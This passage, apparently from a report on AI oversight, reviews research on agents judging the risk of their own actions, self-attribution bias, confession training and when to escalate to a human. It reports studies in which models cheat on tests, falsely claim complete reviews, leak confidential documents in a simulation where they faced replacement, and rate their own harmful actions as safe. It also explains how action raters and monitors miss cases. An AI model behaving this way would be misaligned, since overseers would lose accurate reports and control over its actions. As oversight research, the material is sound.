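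SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out contractors, and an engineer on another team who discovered an incident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. SB 53 probably wouldn't have protected the employees who spoke to Reuters even if they had gone to the attorney general, because a hijacked wiki falls far short of a catastrophic risk.

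New York's act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a suspected violation of the law or a substantial danger to public safety. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and former staff, and in some circumstances people who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act on their report.

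### Why the number of reports says little about the number of incidents

Nobody keeps an independent tally of AI incidents comparable to Airwars' count of civilian deaths. Transluce and Asymmetric Security searched a few public logs for traces of particular agents, and most of what agents do leaves no trace there. The share of incidents that companies fail to report is therefore unknown.

The number of incidents a company publishes depends on how many happen, how many it finds and how many of those it publishes. Suppose two companies honestly publish every incident they find. The first has 100 incidents and finds 60% of them, while the second has 300 and finds 10%. The first would report 60 incidents and the second 30, although the second had three times as many.

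Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for earlier hacking incidents and found four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. The average of about one incident per 120 million transcripts isn't a useful rate, because all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, after an error connected the models to the open internet. The risk per transcript was much higher in those tests and probably much lower elsewhere. The October report also added several kinds of behaviour that Anthropic considered less severe, so the total depends on how severe an action must be to count.

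Reports that nothing happened have the same weakness. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with government systems there. That is reassuring if the review would have caught most such contacts, but OpenAI's list of affected Australian government sites grew from four to six as its review went on.

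Two overlapping lists of incidents can sometimes give an estimate of the total number. If a company finds 20 incidents, outsiders find 15, and five are on both lists, the company has found a third of the outsiders' cases. If it has found a third of all cases, the total is about 60. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, works only if appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. That condition probably doesn't hold for AI incidents, since researchers often start from cases that are already public. The overlap would then be too large and the estimated total too low.

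A company could measure its detection rate more directly by planting fake incidents in its logs. If its reviewers caught 120 of 200 fake incidents, their detection rate would be 60%. If they also found 30 real incidents, the company could estimate that about 50 had occurred. For this estimate to hold, the fake incidents would have to resemble the real ones, but the company can't plant kinds of incidents that nobody there has thought of yet.

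## AI agents rating the risk of their own actions

Developers can ask an AI agent to estimate the risk of an action before it acts. OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for building coding agents, can do this for every command. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) explains that the agent fills in a field rating each action as low, medium, high or unknown risk. If the rating reaches a threshold ("high" by default), the agent pauses until the user approves or rejects the action. Otherwise it goes ahead, and the user may never look at what it did.

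The agent rates an action's risk before taking it, and is in the same position as the plant manager who estimated the damage from her own repair. Developers accept this because asking people to review every action works badly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests and pay less attention as the requests pile up. The agent has also read the files and the user's instructions by then, so asking it for a rating takes little extra computation. This rating is separate from the agent's estimate of whether it will finish the task, which also tends to be too optimistic.

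### The same action in two conversations

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Self-Attribution Bias* by keeping the action the same and changing where it appeared in the conversation. In the fresh-context version, the user showed the action to the model in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the previous-turn version, the action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn version, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

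The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. The main tasks were:

- fixing real software bugs, with automatic tests to show whether each patch worked;
- fixing bugs in code where the researchers had planted comments, supposedly from the project's maintainers, that asked for something insecure;
- handling email at a simulated company, where a model under threat of replacement could leak confidential documents;
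- judging 200 ready-made computer-use scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.

In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when they rated it as their own. All these patches contained a security flaw because the researchers kept only cases in which the model had followed a planted comment.

The ordinary bug fixes provide the best measure of accuracy, because the tests show which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own patches in a fresh context, 0.92 when it rated them in the following turn and 0.89 in the same turn. A score of 0.99 is very high for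 a judgement based on reading code, and harder cases would probably lower all three figures.

The fall in AUROC also shows that the bias was uneven. GPT-5 raised its ratings of broken patches more than its ratings of working ones. If it had added two points to every rating, the ranking would have stayed the same, and a developer could have corrected the error by moving the threshold. For example, it might rate a broken patch 4 and a working one 8 in a fresh context, but 8 and 9 as its own work. A threshold of 6 would then stop the broken patch only in the fresh context. Raising the threshold to 9 would stop it in both cases, but would also stop many good patches that scored slightly lower.

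Some errors were too large for any threshold to catch. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of some genuine leaks of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 when it saw them in a fresh context, but as 0 when they were its own actions. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. The planners' estimate of no civilians at Hatra was the same kind of error.

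### What triggers the bias

Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. In fresh conversations, the researchers described the same insecure patches as the model's own work, as another model's work, or without naming an author. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. Ratings fell much more when the patch appeared in the conversation where the model had written it.

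Khullar and colleagues think that generating an answer acts like a commitment and biases the model's later judgement, much as people tend to defend choices they have already made. A label in a new conversation cannot recreate that commitment. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has identified the mechanism inside the models. In practice, a developer cannot remove the bias by adding "another model wrote this" to the request.

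The gap was largest when models rated their own patches and often vanished when they rated another model's. If the fresh-context request had simply prompted a harsher judgement, the gap should have been the same whoever wrote the patch.

Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more hidden reasoning before it rated insecure code did not consistently reduce its bias in favour of its own work. A model with enough time to think can still start from a favourable view of what it produced. The bias did weaken in some cases with long reasoning, possibly because the conversation then looked less like the one in which the model had written the code. This test covered one model and one task, so it is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

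The bias is easy to miss because developers usually test a rater on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as its own. A developer who saw that result might expect the model to misorder 1 pair in 100, then deploy it to rate its own patches, where it misorders 8 to 11 per 100. Fixed examples did reveal some bias in the computer-use scenarios, so these tests can detect the bias, but not reliably.

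These experiments used short, simple tasks and included only a few cases in which a model caused severe harm without the researchers steering it towards that action. The effect may be larger or smaller in sessions lasting hours. There is also no evidence that the bias is deliberate. Khullar and colleagues consider it very unlikely that these models were scheming to protect themselves, though the consequences for oversight are similar whether or not they were.

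### Knowing, recognising and refraining

An agent may also give a low rating because it fails to recognise the danger, and an accurate rating helps only if the agent or someone else acts on it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used three tests to separate these problems. They started with 328 records of agents doing something risky with simulated tools, such as deleting files to free disk space without checking whether anyone needed them.

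In the knowledge test, a model read a general description of the situation and judged whether the action was risky. In the identification test, it read the detailed record of the same case, including the user's request and each command. In the execution test, it took over as the agent just before the risky step and chose what to do next. Another model graded the choice, and only completely safe behaviour counted as a pass.

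| Model | Knows the risk | Recognises it in the record | Acts safely | Acts safely with safety instructions | Acts safely with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

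Across the nine models in the study, the average pass rate fell from over 99% for knowledge to 78% for identification and 13% for execution. More capable models did not have a clearly smaller gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, had a similar gap to the others.

The first two figures probably make the models look better than they are. Every case was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100%, and the tests did not measure false alarms. The execution figure probably makes agents look worse than they usually are, because the researchers chose situations where an agent had already gone wrong. The gap between the tests is still informative because all three used the same cases.

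Tang and colleagues' remedy relies on models judging actions better when they act as critics. A verifier, which is a second copy of the agent's model with its own instructions, reviews each proposed action before the agent takes it. If the verifier finds a risk, it returns a criticism and the agent tries again. An abstractor first turns the detailed record into a general description, because models recognise risks more easily in that form. In one example, the verifier without the abstractor flagged the date range of some financial data, but with the abstractor it identified that the agent was about to send the data without the user's consent.

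The average rate of safe behaviour for the eight models tested with the remedy rose from 14% to 69%. Simple safety instructions without a verifier raised the rate to 45%, which is more than half of that gain. Even with the verifier, agents did not act completely safely in almost a third of cases. Agents with the verifier were about as helpful as those given only safety instructions.

### What newer models show

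The models in that study date from 2023 to early 2025, and some newer models behave much better in a related test. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) gave 44 model versions the same 20 small programming tasks under three levels of pressure. One of the five automatic tests in each task contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by adding a special case to the code.

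Model versions released before July 2026 cheated in roughly three-quarters of attempts, and later versions cheated in 45%. Claude Opus 5 cheated once in 60 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol never did, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, cheated in 90%. Almost all (99%) of the cheating solutions also passed the four valid tests, so lack of skill does not explain the cheating. The agents had conflicting instructions, however, since the task required them to pass every test. Ozer and colleagues did not ask the models whether cheating was wrong, so these results cannot show whether the gap between knowledge and action has closed. Newer models may also be better at noticing that they are being tested.

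The researchers estimate from a hand-checked sample that about 51% of final reports from agents that cheated mentioned the faulty test, compared with 83% of reports from agents that had not cheated. Mentioning the faulty test is also a weaker admission than saying that the code cheats to pass it.

Agents often hide gaps in ordinary work too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 recent models to review sets of files and report what they had covered. Agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the final report claimed a full review or failed to disclose the gap. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 5, at 59%. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file, so users who trusted the reports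 would have underestimated the remaining risk.

Models also predict better behaviour from themselves than from AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how often they would do things such as lie under pressure or abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and how often "capable AI agents in general" would. On the six evaluations where a high rate was harmful, the models' estimates for themselves averaged 15 percentage points lower than those for AI agents in general. Leading models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models.

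A difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that naming the author hardly affects a rating. Khullar and colleagues' models had a particular patch to inspect, while Blandfort and Pawar's had to predict their own behaviour, which leaves more room for a flattering guess. A developer who needs such a prediction could ask how AI agents in general would behave, since those forecasts were at least as accurate and less favourably biased.

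### Moving the rating out of the agent's conversation

The simplest remedy for self-attribution bias is to copy the proposed action and the relevant history into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. Khullar and colleagues recommend this, and it brought GPT-5's AUROC back up from 0.89 to 0.99. It takes more compute, because the model has to process the history again. It also doesn't correct other errors, such as failing to recognise a danger, which Tang and colleagues' models did in about a fifth of cases.

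A separate rater can have different instructions, information or training from the agent. Claude Code's auto mode uses one to decide whether potentially harmful actions can go ahead without the user's approval. The rater receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the rater to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes the results of earlier commands, which could contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding this material made the rater less accurate.

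The rater blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude's attempted action went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the rater detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) did not authorise Claude to overwrite the project's history.

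People may be much worse than automatic raters at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among their normal permission requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic rater blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. They had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But the difference is large enough that a more careful group would probably still have missed many of the commands. Since August, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting.

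A separate rater can still lack the facts it needs. A command to remove temporary files might delete only those files in one project but delete the source code in another, depending on the script it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. Caper lists the files the command changed, any passwords or keys it read and any connections it attempted, and a rater compares these effects with the user's request. If the rater rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

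On 682 tasks, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 15% to 21% for six existing systems. When the researchers hid the harmful behaviour inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of runs with Caper and at least 35% with the existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. Showing the rater what a command does may therefore matter as much as choosing an independent rater. Caper cannot undo effects outside the workspace, such as a sent email, so it blocks network access during the trial run.

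Developers can combine self-rating with outside checks. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), OpenHands now uses the most severe rating from the agent itself, a set of fixed rules, and an external service. If one of these checks breaks down, the system treats the action as high-risk. The agent can still flag a risk that the other checks missed, but its low rating can no longer overrule them.

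### Training models to confess

Another approach is to train models to report their own misbehaviour accurately. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (December 2025) trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer. They rewarded honesty in the confession independently of success at the task, and the models then rarely failed to report misbehaviour.

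Without the separate reward for honest confessions, a model would learn to stay silent about cheating. Suppose it earns 10 points for an undetected cheat. If it loses those points by confessing, training favours hiding the cheat. Letting it keep the 10 points and adding 2 for an honest confession makes training favour admitting it. But the model still earns points for cheating, so confession training can make misbehaviour more visible without making it less common.

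Rewarding reports can also create new ways to cheat. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models a developer who penalises detected cheating and rewards an agent for reporting that a task is impossible. The result depends partly on the size of the reward and the share of reports the developer checks. Suppose an agent can honestly solve 30% of difficult tasks and earns 1 point for each, an average of 0.3 points per task. If a report of an impossible task earns 0.5 points and the developer checks 20% of reports, a false report earns an average of 0.4 points, more than the agent would earn by trying the task. If the developer checks 60%, the average for a false report falls to 0.2 points, and the agent earns more by trying.

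A confession comes after the action, so it cannot prevent a leak as a risk rating can, but it could help people discover the leak sooner. If OpenAI's agent had confessed to breaking into the Medicare portal, and someone had read the confession, the company could have discovered the breach much sooner. However, developers usually ask for confessions in the same conversation as the action, where self-attribution bias is strongest. Training may overcome that bias, but to find out, a developer would have to test the trained model on its own misbehaviour.

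Confessions can also be false. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers trained hidden goals into some models and then asked models about them. A comparison model with no hidden goal also "confessed" to a specific and worrying aim, and confession rates varied greatly with the wording of the question. Overseers therefore need to check a confession against the agent's logs before treating it as an incident.

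## AI agents deciding when to ask a human

Many AI agents decide for themselves whether to go ahead or ask a person, with no fixed risk rating at which they must stop. The same system therefore estimates the risk and applies the threshold. Researchers usually study this decision through the agent's estimate of its chance of being right, which is easier to check than an estimate of harm because a test or a recorded answer shows whether the agent was right.

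### When asking is cheaper than acting

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, model the choice with two costs. Asking a person always costs some time and effort. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right, but an error costs more than asking would have. If p is the agent's chance of being right, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × cost of an error. The agent should therefore act only if p reaches

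1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If an error is four times as bad as asking, the agent should act only when its chance of being right is above 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If asking counts as a loss of 1, an agent with an 80% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.8 if it acts, so it should act. With a 70% chance, the expected loss is 1.2, so it should ask. C. K. Chow proposed a version of this rule in 1970 for machines that could decline to classify an image or a letter. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that later researchers found the rule works badly when the probabilities are far off.

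Suppose the agent overestimates its chance of being right by 15 points. It will act whenever its true chance is at least 60%, because it then reports 75% or more. Cases with a true chance between 60% and 75% should go to a person but no longer do. At 65%, for example, the agent reports 80% and acts, with an expected loss of 1.4.

The table applies the rule to 100 hypothetical decisions, with true chances spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

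| Agent's estimates | Questions asked | Expected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points too high | 20 | 16 | 84 |
| Accurate | 50 | 6.25 | 75 |
| 15 points too low | 80 | 1 | 84 |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias in either direction. In this example, the two biases have the same cost, but overconfidence is harder to notice. A person who has to answer 80 questions will soon realise that the agent is too cautious, whereas an overconfident agent's ten extra errors may go unnoticed for months.

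The model assumes that the person always gives the right answer. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops this assumption and finds that the threshold becomes the person's chance of being right minus the same cost ratio. If the person is right 90% of the time, the threshold would fall from 75% to 65%. Shaikh also argues that better estimates help more than a cleverer decision rule.

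### How eight models decided

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would keep their bookings, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth set of decisions, about ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as an extra check. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

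Most prompts included a clue about accuracy, such as the fact that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had received a loan. This let the researchers estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, meaning that their fitted escalation rates stayed above half even at perfect accuracy.

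These prompts did not state any costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would have lowered its threshold by 38 points without changing its instructions. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

The researchers then removed the clue and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of cases without the clue, the same share as when the clue implied 85% accuracy, they took 85% as its estimate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged 75–80%. The method is indirect, since a model might escalate less without a clue for reasons unrelated to confidence.

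An average can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to its actual 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and 27 points too high on some toxic comments.

Next, the researchers tried to get two models to use the 75% threshold. They told the models that an error was four times as bad as escalating, let them reason at greater length, or did both. The table shows the share of decisions that matched the best policy.

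| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy clue only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost of errors | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen, because it made better predictions but also escalated less. Qwen needed to be given the cost and to reason about what it implied.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy from the clue, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of asking. The model then made the best decision almost every time, including on the film ratings, which they had left out of the training.

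Without the clue, the share of correct decisions fell from 100% to about 84%. The training had taught the model to use an estimate of its accuracy but not to make one, so it invented a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. This worked well enough when the costs were very unequal. If an error costs 50 times as much as asking, the threshold is 98%, and any figure in the model's usual range leads it to ask. At a cost ratio of four, where the estimate matters most, only 48–68% of its decisions were correct.

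Real agents rarely get such a clue, so their decisions depend on their own estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The tasks were chosen so that each model had a 50% chance of success, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models chose roughly rationally given their stated chances of success, but those chances were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half and began to make money, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting and roughly broke even. Sonnet improved mostly by becoming more cautious overall, since it got no better at telling which tasks it could do.

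### Predicting success on coding tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem on 100 difficult software tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. One agent wrote each patch, and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance that it would work. The second agent could read the code but not run it. It made one estimate from the task description before work began and another after seeing the finished patch. In a third version, it had to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

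The last three rows give the AUROC, here a measure of how well the estimates rank successes above failures, with 0.5 for guessing.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
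| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average estimate was far too high. Across all the methods, the agents gave 62% of failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success. Self-attribution bias cannot explain this, because the agents made their estimates in a new conversation, and in a small comparison GPT and Gemini also overrated each other's patches.

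For all three models, the estimate made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than the one made afterwards, even though the agent had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that once a patch is finished, the agent focuses more on how plausible the code looks and less on how hard the task is. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success before the work because the task required knowing an exact setting name in the Chromium browser. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, and the patch failed. The explanation is plausible, but the differences in AUROC are small and very uncertain. GPT's 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards.

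Watching the work in progress did not help much either. Estimates fell between the early and late stages in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but they fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a supervisor who stepped in whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted both.

Asking the agent to look for bugs lowered the average estimated chance of success by 12 to 15 points. In one task, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave the fix 25%, and it did fail. For Claude and Gemini, estimates fell more on failed patches than on working ones, so the search may have found real evidence, though neither difference was statistically significant. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on working ones, so the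 instruction made it more pessimistic about both, at more than twice the price per task.

### Recalibrating estimates against outcomes

If an agent's estimates are uniformly too high, a developer can lower them without changing the agent's behavior. In recalibration, the developer compares past estimates with actual outcomes and fits a correction that makes each stated probability more accurate. If an agent's patches worked 40% of the time when it estimated an 80% chance of success, the system would replace its next 80% estimate with 40%. Platt scaling, a common method, fits an S-shaped curve to the past results.

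This works very well for averages. Kaddour and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated and actual success rates across groups of similar estimates. Looking for bugs reduced GPT's error from 0.42 to 0.30, while Platt scaling of its ordinary estimates reduced it to 0.01. But a correction that keeps the estimates in the same order cannot change the AUROC, so GPT was still barely better than chance at telling its good patches from its bad ones.

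That matters for a hypothetical agent that takes 100 actions and reports a 95% chance of being right on each. It is right on 98% of the fifty routine actions and 62% of the fifty risky ones, or 80% overall, so recalibration replaces every 95% with 80%. An error is again four times as bad as asking, so the threshold is 75%.

| Reported chance of being right | Brier score | Questions asked | Expected errors | Total cost |
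|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every action | 0.183 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 80% for every action | 0.160 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 98% for routine actions, 62% for risky ones | 0.128 | 50 | 1 | 54 |

Recalibration makes the estimates perfectly calibrated, because the agent's estimate is 80% and it is right 80% of the time. The agent still asks no questions and makes the same 20 errors, 19 of them on risky actions. If it had been right only 70% of the time overall, recalibration would have lowered every estimate below the threshold and sent all 100 actions to a person, including the safe ones.

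The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives a formula that splits it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on how often the agent is right, which here gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The calibration part is the squared gap between 95% and 80%, or 0.0225, and recalibration removes it. Resolution measures how far the estimates separate cases with different success rates. It is zero when every action gets the same number, and 0.0324 if the agent can tell routine actions from risky ones. *Beyond calibration* (2022) proves that even perfect recalibration does not remove the differences among cases with the same score.

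A developer who knows which actions are risky can fit a separate correction for them. Separate corrections would also help with a model like GPT-5-mini, whose errors on loans and comments nearly cancel out, so a single correction would change almost nothing. But each group of actions then needs its own record of outcomes, and the developer has to think of the right groups in advance.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

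Proper scoring rules are ways of marking a probability so that the best report, on average, is the one the forecaster believes. The Brier score is one of them. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 60%, its expected penalty is

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

If it reports 90%, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33, and reporting 30% gives the same penalty. In general, the expected penalty is p × (1 − p) + (report − p)², which is lowest when the report equals p.

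Squaring the gap is essential. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between the report and the outcome, an agent that was 60% confident would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60%, but only 0.40 for reporting 100%. The agent would do best to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

Ordinary training often ignores a model's stated confidence. A correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0, so a lucky guess scores as much as an answer the model knows. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) keeps that point but subtracts the Brier penalty. An honest model with chance p of being right then averages p − p(1 − p), or p², so it still gains by finding better answers. Under other proper scoring rules, a deliberately wrong answer can score higher than an honest guess. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest 50% guess would average 0.5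 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0.

On questions that required combining facts from several documents, the new reward reduced a small model's calibration error to 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training. Accuracy barely changed, at 62% instead of 63%. The AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, which recalibration could not have achieved. The calibration error was still 0.21 on other kinds of questions, so the improvement in calibration only partly carried over.

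Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent that did simulated household tasks through text commands. The agent stated its confidence at every step, and the training compared each statement with whether the whole task succeeded. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mostly learned which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, so its estimates would be more useful for assigning work than for stopping an attempt that was going wrong.

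A scoring rule rewards honesty only about outcomes that somebody records. If an agent makes errors in 20% of cases and the tests catch half of them, it scores best by reporting a 10% chance of error. The penalty for exaggerating must also outweigh any reward for avoiding review. If an agent has a 60% chance of being right but reports 75% to get past the threshold, its expected penalty rises by only 0.15², or 0.0225. A training reward for finishing tasks without interruption could easily exceed that.

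### Errors are not harm

All these studies count errors, and most treat every error as equally bad, whether the errors are wrong predictions about films or failed patches. But an agent working in a company's systems may make one error that wastes a minute and another that deletes customer records. To apply the cost rule, the agent needs to estimate both its chance of being right and the damage an error would do. None of these experiments tested whether models can estimate the damage.

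Small errors in an agent's probability estimates matter much more when the stakes are high. If a wrong action is 1,000 times as bad as asking, the agent should act without asking only when it is at least 99.9% likely to be right. An agent that reports 99.95% when its true chance is 99% is overconfident by less than one percentage point, which would hardly affect its calibration error. But it has understated the risk twentyfold, and acting will be ten times as bad as asking on average. This overconfidence is also hard to detect, because an agent with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 actions. A developer can collect that many results for routine edits, but not for something an agent does twice a year.

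### Results for newer models

Coding models have improved so much that some older results are out of date. In October 2026, Scale Labs, which runs AI benchmarks, listed several models with success rates above 99% on a second version of SWE-bench Pro. A model that nearly always succeeds can hardly overestimate its chances, so researchers now need harder tasks to measure overconfidence.

Overconfidence is still common among AI agents but no longer universal. In the preliminary study *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild whole programs from scratch and then guess their own test scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol was also consistently too optimistic, sometimes claiming a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more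 than 10 points. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success before starting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its chances by 13 to 15 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41.

Newer agents are also much better at asking for missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or muddled three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could get each fact by asking a simulated person the right question. Models solved 75–89% of the tasks when given all the facts, but only 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask. GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

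By December 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 65 and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 77 on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, compared with 10 for GPT-5.4 and 38 for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores appear to be percentages of tasks solved. Older models could already solve most of the tasks when they had the facts, so much of the gain probably comes from better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions by rewarding relevant ones and penalising irrelevant ones, and practice on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks.

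The benchmark tests whether an agent notices a gap in its instructions. An agent could do well on it and still delete a database without asking, if the instructions seemed clear and it was sure it was right. Even cautious models can be badly wrong in such cases. When Claude Opus 5 tried to rebuild the software behind the PHP programming language, it recognised that the work had gone badly but still guessed a score of about 70%, when the actual score was 7%. GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar guess about its own attempt, which scored 14.5%.

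## Who chooses and pays the outside assessor: factories in Gujarat and AI developers

An outside assessor can correct an actor's underestimate of its own harm, but if the actor chooses and pays the assessor, the assessor also has a reason to report a low figure. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a solution to this problem in a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

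### Pollution audits in Gujarat

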